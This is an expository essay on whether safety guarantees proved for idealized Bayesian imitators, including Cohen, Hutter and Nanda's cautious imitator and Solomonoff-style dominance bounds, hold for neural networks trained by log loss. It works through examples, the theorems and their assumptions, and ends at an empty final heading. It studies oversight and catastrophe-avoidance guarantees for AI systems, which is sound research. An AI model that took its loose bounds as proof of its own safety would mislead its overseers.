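# Do the guarantees proved for idealized Bayesian imitators hold for trained neural networks?

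## Imitators, Bayes mixtures and trained networks

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns how to act from a record of someone else acting. The system is called the imitator, and the one it learns from is the demonstrator. The demonstrator is usually a person but can be any policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to actions given everything that has happened so far. At each step, the imitator assigns a probability to every action the demonstrator might take next, then samples an action according to those probabilities. If a driver brakes at a certain kind of junction nine times out of ten, a good imitator of that driver also brakes there nine times out of ten.

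The imitators most people know are language models. Their history is the text so far, their next action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and their demonstrators are the people who wrote the training text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning, the most basic and widely used algorithm in imitation learning.

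Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, proved, roughly, that if an event would almost never happen with the demonstrator acting throughout, it remains unlikely when their cautious imitator acts instead. This is attractive for safety because nobody has to list the dangers in advance. But the proof is about a learner that weighs every hypothesis in a possibly huge class, while the imitators people use are neural networks, which are produced by a quite different procedure.

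### Hypotheses and their weights

A hypothesis here is a complete probabilistic model of the demonstrator: for every possible history, it gives a probability to every next action. Before any data arrive, a Bayesian imitator gives each hypothesis ν in its class a positive number w(ν), the prior weight, and the weights add up to at most 1. Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, builds the predictor from these ingredients. The Bayes mixture ξ gives a sequence of actions x the probability

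ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x),

where the sum runs over the class and ν(x) is the probability of the whole sequence under ν. Once the imitator has seen x, Bayes' rule turns each prior weight into a posterior weight,

w(ν | x) = w(ν) · ν(x) / ξ(x),

so a hypothesis gains weight when it gave the data more probability than the mixture did. To predict the next action, the imitator averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, using the posterior weights. It never has to decide which hypothesis is true.

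The proofs rely mainly on one consequence of the first formula. No term in the sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least w(ν) · ν(x) for every hypothesis ν and every sequence x. This property is called dominance. Dominance holds wherever the data come from, but it becomes useful when the class of hypotheses contains the true demonstrator. The assumption that it does is called realizability.

### A worked example

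Suppose a clerk sends each form to desk A or desk B, choosing at random without looking at the form. An imitator gives prior weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 to the hypotheses that the clerk chooses A with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The probability it first predicts for A is the weighted average, 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5.

The clerk chooses A. Multiplying each hypothesis's weight by the probability it assigned to A gives 0.05, 0.25 and 0.20. Dividing these by their sum, 0.5, gives posterior weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. With these weights, the next prediction for A is 0.59. The table continues this calculation through five forms.

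| Choices so far | Weight on 0.2 | Weight on 0.5 | Weight on 0.8 | Mixture's probability of A | Next choice | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 | A | 1.00 |
| A | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.590 | A | 0.76 |
| AA | 0.034 | 0.424 | 0.542 | 0.653 | B | 1.53 |
| AAB | 0.078 | 0.610 | 0.312 | 0.570 | A | 0.81 |
| AABA | 0.027 | 0.535 | 0.438 | 0.623 | A | 0.68 |
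| AABAA | 0.009 | 0.429 | 0.562 | 0.666 | | |

The last column is the log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the imitator gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and a prediction of one half loses exactly one bit whatever happens. Over the five forms the mixture loses 4.78 bits. If the clerk's true rate is 0.8, an imitator that used this rate from the start would have lost 3.61 bits, which is 1.17 bits less. Because the true hypothesis had a prior weight of one quarter, dominance guarantees that the mixture's total loss never exceeds that hypothesis's loss by more than log₂ 4 = 2 bits, however many forms there are.

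Averaged over the sequences that the true demonstrator would produce, this extra loss is the KL divergence from the demonstrator to the predictor. Expected log loss equals the demonstrator's entropy plus this KL divergence (Fan, 2026, *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*). No imitator can reduce the entropy, so lowering the expected log loss on a demonstrator's data means lowering the KL divergence to that demonstrator. For example, a clerk with a rate of 0.8 has an entropy of 0.72 bits per form, which comes from the clerk's randomness. An imitator that always predicts 0.5 has an expected log loss of 1 bit per form, and the remaining 0.28 bits are KL divergence. Swapping the two distributions changes the divergence: if the clerk's rate is 0.5 and the imitator always predicts 0.8, it is 0.32 bits.

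If the clerk's true rate is 0.65, which is not among the three hypotheses, nearly all the weight eventually moves to 0.5, the nearest of them in KL divergence. The mixture then keeps losing about 0.066 bits more per form than a predictor that knows the true rate, so the total extra loss grows without limit and the two-bit cap no longer applies. A richer class that includes the true rate can avoid this steady loss. Hutter works through the case of a coin whose rate may be any number between 0 and 1, with weight spread evenly. The mixture then reduces to Laplace's rule, which sets the probability of A to the number of A's so far plus one, divided by the number of observations plus two. After AABAA that gives 5/7, or 0.714. The class now contains every possible rate, but no single rate has positive weight, and the bound on the total extra loss grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of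 observations.

### What gradient descent produces

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. (They are also called weights, but are unrelated to prior weights.) Training starts from random values. The algorithm measures the network's log loss on a batch of text, works out which direction to change each parameter to lower that loss, and moves every parameter a small step in that direction. It repeats this many times with other batches. Training ends with one setting of the parameters, without a list of rival hypotheses or a record of how well other settings fit the same data.

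Rohatgi and colleagues describe the ideal outcome of such training as maximum likelihood, which means choosing, from all the models the network could express, the one that gives the training data the highest probability. For the clerk, maximum likelihood among the three hypotheses picks 0.8 after AABAA, so it predicts A with probability 0.8, while the mixture predicts 0.67. It would also have picked 0.8 after the first form alone. If every rate is allowed, the best fit to a single A is a rate of 1, which gives B zero probability, while Laplace's rule still gives B one third. The gap narrows with plenty of data. When the model class contains the demonstrator, maximum likelihood also has a guarantee that does not worsen with the length of the sequence, but Rohatgi and colleagues show that this guarantee fails when the class does not contain the demonstrator.

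The Bayesian alternative is to put a prior on the parameters and try to compute the posterior over them. According to *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026), the exact posterior cannot be computed for deep networks, because the loss has very many dimensions and no simple shape, and sampling methods do not scale beyond shallow architectures. Standard practice is therefore to keep a single estimate of the parameters.

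### Two places where a network might be Bayesian

People who call neural networks Bayesian may be making a claim about training or about the forward pass, which is the computation from input to output with the parameters fixed.

Training could make a network's forward pass Bayesian. Suppose a network is trained on the records of many thousands of clerks, of whom a quarter choose A at a rate of 0.2, half at 0.5 and a quarter at 0.8. It then sees AAB from an unfamiliar clerk and must predict the next choice. Among all the clerks whose records begin AAB, a proportion of 0.570 choose A next, so predicting A with probability 0.570 gives the lowest average log loss. Training therefore pushes the network towards the mixture's answer, even though nobody gave it the three hypotheses or their weights. Feder and Urbanke (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Learning Source Structure*. They trained small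 transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on sequences of coin flips. They drew a new bias for each sequence, either from the two values 0.2 and 0.8 or evenly from all values between 0 and 1. With the parameters frozen, each network's predictions on new sequences followed those of the Bayes predictor for its own training distribution.

The general result behind such experiments is that the predictor with the lowest expected log loss, over tasks drawn from a prior, is the Bayes predictor for that prior. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) gives a short proof. Training would reach this predictor only with unlimited data and an unlimited network, and even then, matching its predictions would not show how the network computes them. In what researchers call amortized inference, the network learns the map from histories to predictions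 once, during training, and then reuses it without working through Bayes' rule. Feder and Urbanke caution that agreement in loss does not establish that a network computes a posterior.

In training, the hypotheses are settings of the parameters, and the data are the entire training set. The Bayesian claim is that the optimizer's choice resembles a draw from the posterior over settings. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives theoretical conditions for this: small steps, batches much smaller than the data set, and gradient noise that changes slowly from one setting to the next. Gradient descent then behaves like a random process that, if it runs long enough, settles into a tempered posterior, which is sharper or flatter than the exact one. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) supports the claim experimentally. It compares how often repeated training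 of standard networks arrived at each function with that function's posterior probability. The two correlated well, and the paper concludes that gradient descent acts "to first order like a Bayesian optimiser".

Even if that is right, a draw from the posterior is not an average over it. After AABAA, a draw lands on the hypothesis 0.8 about 56% of the time and on 0.5 about 43% of the time, and the prediction is then the value drawn instead of the average, 0.666. Dominance is a property of the average, not of a single draw. A network could therefore make Bayesian predictions in its forward pass without being trained by Bayesian updating, and the reverse is also possible. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) makes the same distinction: trained sequence models can approximate Bayesian prediction in controlled tasks, but it does not follow that gradient training is Bayesian updating over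 the parameters. Agarwal and colleagues likewise say they are not claiming a posterior over network weights.

For one task in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on draws from a fixed set of urns, each with its own mix of coloured balls. A network can solve this task with a memorizing predictor, which puts its prior only on the urns it has seen, or a generalizing predictor, which allows for every possible urn. Both are Bayes mixtures, but over different classes. The networks behaved like the generalizing predictor when there were many urns. With an intermediate number of urns, they shifted towards the memorizing predictor as training continued. Wurgaft and colleagues model this shift as a posterior over the two predictors, which training updates according to how well each fits the data and how complex it is. With three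 fitted constants, the model closely predicted the networks' outputs. This is good evidence for a Bayesian description of training in small tasks with two known candidate predictors, but it does not show that gradient descent carries out the Bayesian calculation.

The distinction matters for the guarantees because the demonstrator in the forward pass differs from the demonstrator in training. In the forward pass, the demonstrator is the writer of the document, the hypotheses are the kinds of writer in the training data, and the prior weight is how common each kind is. In training, the demonstrator is the whole process that generated the data, and its prior weight would have to come from the architecture and the random starting point. Feder and Urbanke separate two losses. The network incurs one across training sequences, while learning the Bayes predictor, and the other within each sequence,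 while identifying the source of that sequence. The two-bit cap for the clerk applies only to the second loss.

### From pretrained imitator to deployed model

The chatbots and agents that people use are no longer plain imitators. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe the usual sequence in *The Persona Selection Model*. Pretraining produces a predictor of human text, and post-training then adjusts the parameters to reinforce the responses that developers prefer. When post-training uses reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, Fan's formula gives the ideal result. The new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the pretrained model would give an answer one time in a million, and that answer's reward exceeds that of every alternative by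 14β, its new probability is about 55%. Practical algorithms only approximate this formula, but it shows that an upper bound on the probability of unlikely behaviour may not hold after post-training. Marks and colleagues argue that a deployed assistant still behaves largely like a character learned in pretraining. They are unsure how complete that account is, and it doesn't include a bound, so a theorem about imitators applies at most to the pretrained model.

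The pretrained model has to be checked against each assumption of the proofs separately. The basic prediction bounds need a class with positive prior weights, realizability, and predictions that come from the exact mixture. Cohen and colleagues also need an imitator that keeps an exact posterior over a finite or countable class containing the demonstrator, and that can hand any decision to a demonstrator who is always available. The imitator's caution parameter, α, must be smaller than the prior weight of the true hypothesis. For the strongest results, the consequences of an action must also not depend on whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. Cohen and colleagues concede that realizability is infeasible in many real contexts, and that they can offer no general guidance on estimating the weight that α depends on. For trained networks, the question is which of these assumptions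 each proof uses, and which of them a network fitted by gradient descent to human text meets, exactly or closely enough for the conclusion to hold.

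## What is proved about idealized Bayesian imitators

The two-bit cap on the clerk's forms is a simple case of a general theorem about prediction. The theorem covers an imitator that only predicts, while the demonstrator chooses every action. Proving anything about an imitator that acts for itself is harder, and Cohen and colleagues had to change the algorithm to do it.

### From dominance to a bound on total error

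Write μ for the true demonstrator and w for its prior weight. By dominance, the mixture ξ gives every sequence x a probability of at least w · μ(x). Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

log₂ (μ(x) / ξ(x)) ≤ log₂ (1/w).

The left side is the mixture's extra log loss on x, so this is the clerk's two-bit cap for a general w.

Averaging the left side over the demonstrator's own sequences gives the KL divergence from μ to ξ, which is therefore also at most log₂(1/w). By the chain rule, the KL divergence over n steps is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. Because the bound does not depend on n, this sum never exceeds log₂(1/w), so the expected divergence per step must approach zero as the sequence continues.

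The last step turns bits into errors in probability. Take the difference between the demonstrator's and the mixture's probability for each possible next action, square the differences and add them up. This sum is at most the KL divergence measured with natural logarithms, which is ln 2 (about 0.69) times the divergence in bits. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, state the inequality in that form. Multiplying it by the cap gives

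total expected squared error ≤ ln(1/w).

Suppose w is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. The total KL divergence is then at most 20 bits, and the total squared error over an unlimited future is at most 13.9. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows that the expected number of steps at which the mixture's probability for a given action is wrong by more than ε is at most the total squared error divided by ε². With ε = 0.1 that is 1,386 steps, and the chance of more than a hundred times as many is below 1%. Halving w adds one bit to the KL bound, so with equal prior weights, making the class a thousand times larger adds about ten bits.

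The bound limits the total error but not when it occurs. A wrong hypothesis that matches the demonstrator for a million steps and then differs loses no weight during those steps. When it first differs, the mixture may give the wrong action a high probability, and a single bad error is well within the bound of 13.9.

Hutter also covers the case where the true demonstrator is missing from the class but a close relative is present. If the total KL divergence from the demonstrator to the relative is at most c bits, the cap becomes log₂(1/w) + c, where w is now the relative's weight. However, c must bound the divergence over the whole sequence. For the clerk with a true rate of 0.65, c is 66 bits after a thousand forms and keeps growing. This problem does not arise when the demonstrator is a fixed blend of hypotheses in the class, because the mixture still dominates the blend.

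### Solomonoff induction

These results hold for any countable class of hypotheses. Solomonoff induction uses the class of all computable hypotheses and gives each a prior weight w of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The cap log₂(1/w) is then roughly K. Li and Teng state the classical result that a single predictor has a total squared error of order K in every computable environment. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), if the sequence is deterministic, then one minus the probability that the predictor assigns to the correct next symbol, summed over all time steps, is at most K ln 2. For a sequence generated by a 1,000-bit program, this sum is at most about 693.

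Solomonoff induction makes realizability a very weak assumption, because it only requires that some program represent the demonstrator. However, it gives any complicated demonstrator a tiny w, and how tiny w is for a human is disputed. K also depends on the programming language, but switching between two general-purpose languages changes it by at most a constant.

The bound on total error requires the whole sequence to be predictable. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) consider sequences in which only some positions follow a computable pattern, such as a sequence where every second bit repeats the previous bit and the others are arbitrary. Earlier work had shown that the error on the repeated bits tends to zero, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that for some patterns the total error is infinite. This matters for imitation because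 an imitator sees actions mixed with observations from an environment that may not be computable. Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by making each hypothesis a policy, which assigns probabilities to actions given the observations.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a short proof that no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. Suppose a program could compute the predictor M. Then another program could use it to generate a sequence of bits, always choosing a bit to which M assigns a probability of at most one half. M therefore assigns the first t bits a probability of at most 2⁻ᵗ. But a program generates this sequence, so it is one of the hypotheses and has some fixed positive weight w. By dominance, M must then assign the first t bits a probability of at least w for every t. This is a contradiction once 2⁻ᵗ is less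 than w, so M is not computable.

The same construction works against any computable predictor, including a neural network. For each one, there is a computable sequence on which it loses at least one bit at every step, so it can satisfy a bound like Solomonoff's only over a smaller class.

A computer can still approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2 to the power of minus the program's length to a running total each time a program prints x. A prediction, however, is a ratio of two such totals, so its estimate can rise or fall. The calculation also does not show how close the approximation is.

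### Why a good predictor can be a dangerous actor

Dominance gives a lower bound on the mixture's probabilities, but safety requires an upper bound, so that the imitator rarely does what the demonstrator would almost never do.

An imitator can satisfy the theorem's bound and still be almost certain to do something the demonstrator never does. Suppose the demonstrator never presses a certain button, and that the true hypothesis has prior weight 2⁻²⁰ while every other hypothesis predicts that the demonstrator will press it immediately. The KL divergence from the demonstrator to the mixture is exactly 20 bits, which the theorem permits. However, an imitator that samples its first action from the mixture presses the button with probability 0.999999. Observing one action from the demonstrator before acting would have ruled out every wrong hypothesis.

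A safety argument needs to control the KL divergence in the other direction, from the imitator to the demonstrator, which is infinite in this example. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) also argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a Bayesian imitator can be relied on to keep only the divergence from the demonstrator to the imitator small.

Most formal work on imitation avoids the problem of first encounters by assuming that the environment resets. Under that assumption, a driving system can learn from crashes because it gets a new car after each one. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda wanted results for environments that never reset, even during training, so that the system has only one car.

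### The cautious imitator

Their imitator starts with a finite or countable set of policies that might describe the demonstrator, each with a positive prior weight. At every step it does four things.

1. It computes the posterior weight of each policy. Only actions that the demonstrator chose count as evidence, so the imitator does not learn from its own behaviour.
2. It ranks the policies by posterior weight and forms the top set. A policy belongs to this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the policies ranked above it. The top set never has more than 1/α members.
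3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives to that action, and acts with those probabilities.
4. Because the policies disagree, these minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, θ, the imitator queries: the demonstrator chooses the action, and the imitator learns from the choice.

In the clerk example, the weights on the rates 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 after AABAA are 0.009, 0.429 and 0.562. With α = 0.05, the top set contains the rates 0.5 and 0.8 but not 0.2. The lowest probability in this set is 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B, so the imitator sends the form to A with probability 0.5, to B with probability 0.2, and asks the clerk with probability 0.3. With α = 0.005, the top set also includes the rate 0.2, so the imitator chooses each desk with probability 0.2 and asks the clerk with probability 0.6.

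The safety argument bounds the probability that each action is taken. If the true policy is in the top set, the minimum for action a is at most the demonstrator's probability d(a). When the imitator queries, which happens with probability θ, the demonstrator chooses the action, so a again has probability d(a). The total probability of a is therefore at most (1 + θ) · d(a), which is zero for any action the demonstrator would never take. In the example with α = 0.05 and a true rate of 0.8, desk B receives the form with probability 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.26, which equals the bound of 1.3 times the clerk's 0.2.

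All this requires the true policy to be in the top set, but it need not have the largest posterior weight. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) note that when observations depend on one another, the weight on the true hypothesis may never approach 1. They use similar caution to bound the risk of a proposed action, by looking for a plausible hypothesis that is pessimistic about it.

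### The five theorems

To shorten the formulas, let s = |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12), where |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the prior weight of the true demonstrator policy.

By Theorem 2, the true policy stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. The other safety results depend on this theorem. The proof follows the inverse of the true policy's posterior weight, which starts at 1/w. Each time the demonstrator acts, the inverse weight can go up or down, but its expected value never rises. For example, if a clerk picks A with probability 0.8 and the inverse weight starts at 4, it falls to 2.5 if the clerk picks A and rises to 10 if the clerk picks B, so its expected value is 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 4. A non-negative quantity whose expected value never rises has at most an α/w chance of ever climbing from 1/w to 1/α. With w = 2⁻²⁰ and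 α = 2⁻³⁰, the chance that the true policy ever drops out of the top set is at most about one in a thousand.

Theorem 1 limits the queries. If θ_t is the probability of a query at step t, then

E[Σ θ_t³] ≤ s,

where the sum runs over all time. This is what Cohen and colleagues mean when they say that the query probability goes to zero "in mean cube". The imitator may go on asking forever, but less and less often, and the expected number of queries in the first t steps is at most s^(1/3) · t^(2/3). The cube arises because disagreement within the top set has a bound on its squares, but only over data that the imitator actually sees. It sees the demonstrator act with probability θ, which supplies the third factor.

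Theorem 3 bounds the imitator's error. Let d_t be the sum, over all actions, of the differences between the demonstrator's probability and the probability with which the imitator takes the action unassisted. If the truth stays in the top set, the expected sum of d_t³ is at most s / (1 − α/w). This follows almost immediately from Theorem 1, since d_t is then at most θ_t. The first three theorems are needed together, because an imitator that always queried would match the demonstrator perfectly but be useless.

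Theorems 4 and 5 compare whole courses of events, and they require fairness: neither the environment nor the demonstrator may respond to whether the imitator or the demonstrator picked an action. Over t steps, and given that the truth stays in the top set, Theorem 4 bounds the KL divergence from the imitator's course of events to the demonstrator's by

s^(1/3) · t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w).

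This is the direction that the plain mixture could not control. The total may keep growing, but the average per step goes to zero.

Theorem 5 covers any bad event that can happen within t steps. Let p be its probability when the demonstrator acts throughout, and let u = t²s / 27p. The probability that the event happens with the imitator acting, while the truth stays in the top set, is at most

t²s / (ln u − 3 ln ln(1 + u^(1/3)))³.

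This bound goes to zero as p does, and in this sense unlikely events remain unlikely. But it shrinks very slowly. Squaring an already tiny p divides the bound by only about eight.

Even in the slightly sharper form that appears in the proof, the bound in Theorem 5 falls below 1 only when p is smaller than exp(−(t²s)^(1/3)). For the clerk, with w = 1/4, α = 0.05 and five forms, s is 1,728,000 and p has to be below about 10⁻¹⁵². The inequality behind the theorem gives a much better bound in a run this short. Each step multiplies the probability of any course of events by at most 1 + θ, which is at most 2, so five forms multiply it by at most 32. The theorem's formula improves on this doubling bound only after roughly 3s steps, which for the clerk is about five million forms. Theorem 5 is therefore best read as a proof that a general bound exists, because its constants are too loose to rely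 on.

The full probability of the bad event also includes α/w, the chance of losing the true model, which does not shrink as p does. Limiting the risk to one in a billion requires setting α to about a billionth of w, and the query bound grows with the cube of 1/α.

### What caution costs

The plain mixture's total error is at most ln(1/w). The corresponding bound for the cautious imitator is s, which depends on a parameter α that must be smaller than w. If α is a thousandth of w, s is approximately 24 billion times |A| / w⁴. Halving w while keeping that ratio adds 0.69 to the mixture's bound and multiplies the cautious imitator's by 16. With w = 2⁻²⁰, α = 2⁻³⁰ and two actions, s is about 6 × 10³⁴, while the mixture's bound is 13.9.

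The factor of 1/w comes from predicting with a few leading hypotheses instead of all of them. When the leading hypotheses change, probability can be counted twice, and the proof bounds this extra amount by 1/w. The proof then shows that a weighted average of the leading hypotheses converges to the truth. A hypothesis with only a share α of the weight can be wrong by about 1/α times as much as the average, which becomes a factor of 1/α² because the bound is on squared errors. The remaining factor of 1/α is the largest possible number of leading hypotheses.

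The rule that always predicts with the hypothesis of highest posterior weight has the same weakness. Its bound on total squared error is of order 1/w, or about a million when w = 2⁻²⁰, and *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* shows that this bound cannot be improved in general.

Some of the cautious imitator's queries are also unavoidable. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the paper, constructed a case with N equally weighted hypotheses and N decisions. On each decision, a different hypothesis disagrees with all the rest. The dissenter is wrong every time except once, when it is the true hypothesis and all the others predict a catastrophic action. An imitator that doesn't know which decision that is has to query on all N, so the number of queries grows at least in proportion to 1/w. Cohen agreed but thought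 the case unrealistic, because real observations would usually rule out a large share of the wrong hypotheses at once, and the number of queries would then grow only logarithmically.

The gap between linear and quartic remains open, and Cohen and colleagues do not know whether a better rate is possible. They suggest a partial remedy, which is to let the demonstrator act for the first N steps and then use the posterior as the new prior. They argue informally that the true policy's weight will often be far larger by then. This argument fails when most of the hypotheses behave alike during those N steps.

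### The toy experiment

Cohen and colleagues also tested the imitator in a small simulation, where it works for a travel agency with three clients. When a client needs a restaurant, the demonstrator chooses four yes-or-no features, such as whether it should have a Michelin star. She says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for each client and feature, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible demonstrator policies. A client quits if the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the correct one. For example, a client who always wants a star quits the first time a restaurant lacks one.

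With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator ran for 2¹⁵ (32,768) steps in each of 20 runs with different random seeds. It queried the demonstrator about 487 times per run, with a spread of about 53, and no client quit. Clients make requests on roughly three steps in eight, so the imitator handled about 96% of requests without querying the demonstrator.

At step 1,000 of one run, the policies in the top set gave probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44 for one combination of features for the second client. As a caution, the imitator used the lowest, 0.11, even though it came from a policy with only about a four-millionth of the posterior weight.

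The theorems could not have predicted so good a result. If the half-million policies start with equal weights, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to constrain a run of 32,768 steps. The experiment suggests that the algorithm can do far better than its worst-case bound, as its designers hoped. But the setting is very favourable, because the class includes the true demonstrator by construction, twelve numbers describe her completely, and the clients' requests are random and do not depend on the imitator's earlier recommendations.

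### What the proofs need

1. Realizability. Every bound above depends on it, although the plain mixture tolerates a close substitute if the total divergence stays finite. Cohen and colleagues leave approximate realizability outside their proofs. They think it plausible that if the best approximation in the class rarely causes a bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it too.

2. Exact posterior weights. The mixture's bound needs the weighted average itself, and the cautious imitator also needs the weights one by one, since they decide which policies enter the top set. The proof that the truth stays there uses Bayes' rule exactly. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues describe both kinds of imitator as intractable and in need of approximation.

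3. A usable lower bound on w. The plain mixture works without anyone knowing w, which appears only in the analysis. The cautious imitator needs a value of α below w before it starts. If α is too large, the truth may drop out of the top set and the safety results no longer apply. If α is needlessly small, the imitator asks for help far more often than it has to.

4. Lifelong learning, with a demonstrator on call. The imitator has no separate deployment phase: it may query at any step, and it updates on every answer. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show that the need for help runs deep. In general, any learner either queries its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They also give an algorithm whose query rate falls to zero when the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in a standard sense.

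5. An environment that treats both actors alike. Theorems 4 and 5 depend on this fairness condition. A client who cancels on learning that software wrote the recommendation breaks this condition, even if the recommendation is word for word what the demonstrator would have sent.

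## The view that training by log loss carries the guarantees over

Nobody can compute exact posterior weights for a very large class of hypotheses, but a network may not need them. If developers train it by log loss on sequences from many sources, its best possible predictions are those of a Bayes mixture over these sources, and anything that lowers its expected loss brings its predictions closer to the mixture's. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, including Hutter, develop this fact into a general account of language models in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026). Hutter and Cohen have also argued, using a separate argument, that advanced imitators are probably safe.

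### Why the best predictor is the mixture

Suppose each training sequence arises in two steps. Chance picks a source ν with probability w(ν), and the source then generates a sequence x. Someone who sees only the sequences meets x with probability Σ w(ν) · ν(x), which is the formula for the Bayes mixture ξ. The expected log loss of any predictor q on such data splits into two terms:

E[−log₂ q(x)] = E[−log₂ ξ(x)] + E[log₂ (ξ(x) / q(x))].

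The first term on the right is the entropy of the mixture, which training cannot change. The second is the KL divergence from ξ to q, which is the approximation gap η. It is never negative and is zero only when q gives every sequence the same probability as ξ. Lowering the expected log loss therefore lowers η.

For the earlier population of clerks, with rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in the proportions 1:2:1, the entropy of the mixture over records of five forms is 4.82 bits. A network that ignored the record and always predicted one half would have a log loss of 5 bits, so its gap is 0.18 bits. This gap is an average over clerks, and the network's loss is 0.14 bits lower than the mixture's on clerks whose rate is 0.5 and 0.50 bits higher on the rest. Because η weights each source by how common it is, a network can predict a rare source poorly without adding much to η.

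If η were zero, the bounds on prediction would hold for the network's forward pass, with w equal to a source's share of the training data. For a kind of writer who produces one document in a million, the network's extra loss on a document of any length would be at most about 20 bits. The theorems about the cautious imitator would still not apply, because the network outputs only the averaged prediction and not the separate hypotheses.

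### How the argument reached language models

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, set out the argument for networks with a memory. They also trained a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time. The training sequences were coin flips, with a new bias for each sequence. The network's memory states formed a lattice much like the one that results from counting heads and tails, and these counts are enough to apply Bayes' rule here. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) confirmed on simple tasks that such networks, once trained, behave almost exactly like Bayes-optimal agents.

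Ortega and colleagues explicitly set aside how good the approximation is and assume that training gives a predictor close to the mixture for the most probable sequences. This assumption is natural for prediction, but safety guarantees mostly concern improbable sequences.

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, made the method practical for small data sets. They draw a data set from a chosen prior, hide one of its labels and train a transformer to predict that label from the rest. They prove that the training loss equals the expected KL divergence from the exact Bayesian prediction to the network's prediction, plus a constant. A network that minimizes this loss therefore makes the exact prediction, provided that some setting of its parameters can represent it. This is a very favourable case, because the designers know the prior and can generate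 as much data from it as they like.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to language models. In its setup, the writer of each document first draws a concept from a prior, such as the format of a short biography, in which a name is followed by a nationality and then an occupation. A hidden Markov model, which moves at random between unseen states and emits a word from each, then produces the text. Given a prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German", followed by more examples like it, the language model has to infer the concept. Xie and colleagues prove that the language model's most likely answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows, even though such prompts look unlike the training documents. The proof requires the true concept to differ enough from the other concepts.

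Xie and colleagues assume that the true concept is in the family and that the model fits the pretraining distribution exactly, which means η = 0. Their theorem also covers only the most probable answer. An imitator samples from its whole distribution, so the other probabilities must be right too.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, extended the argument to Solomonoff induction. They fed random programs to a universal computer and used the outputs as training data. With no limits on program length or running time, such outputs follow Solomonoff's prior, so the best predictor is Solomonoff induction. In practice, the training data must come from a truncated version of the prior, which approaches the full prior as the limits rise. The argument also assumes that the network can represent the best predictor and that training will find it, and Grau-Moya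 and colleagues call these assumptions "unrealistic".

### Pretraining as amortized Bayesian prediction

Genewein and colleagues conclude from these results that large pretrained models in effect carry out amortized Bayesian prediction, which is more than matching statistical patterns. A large collection of text, code and mathematics is the output of many different processes. To predict the next token well, a network has to infer which process produced the context, and training stores the method for doing so in the parameters.

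Supporters of this view can compare networks trained on small synthetic sources with exact Bayesian algorithms, and the match is often very close. For language models no exact answer is available, so they turn to compression, since a predictor with low log loss can also encode data in few bits. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained only on text, compressed image data to 48.0% of its original size and audio to 21.0%. The specialized formats reached 61.7% for images (PNG) and 30.3% for audio (FLAC). These figures leave out the size of the model, which is far larger than the data, but they do show that the model can find regularities in unfamiliar material from context alone.

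This evidence is indirect. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that any sufficiently general predictor will exploit visible statistical regularities, so good compression is compatible with something like Solomonoff induction but isn't evidence of it. The objection is sound, but it weakens the claim about Solomonoff induction more than the claim about mixtures, because the loss decomposition holds for any fixed training distribution.

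Genewein and colleagues write that the gap between today's models and the optimum is "still large today and will always remain non-zero". They also report that other researchers found systematic departures from Bayesian behaviour in leading language models. Their theory covers the trained network's predictions but not the course of training.

### Cohen and Hutter's safety argument

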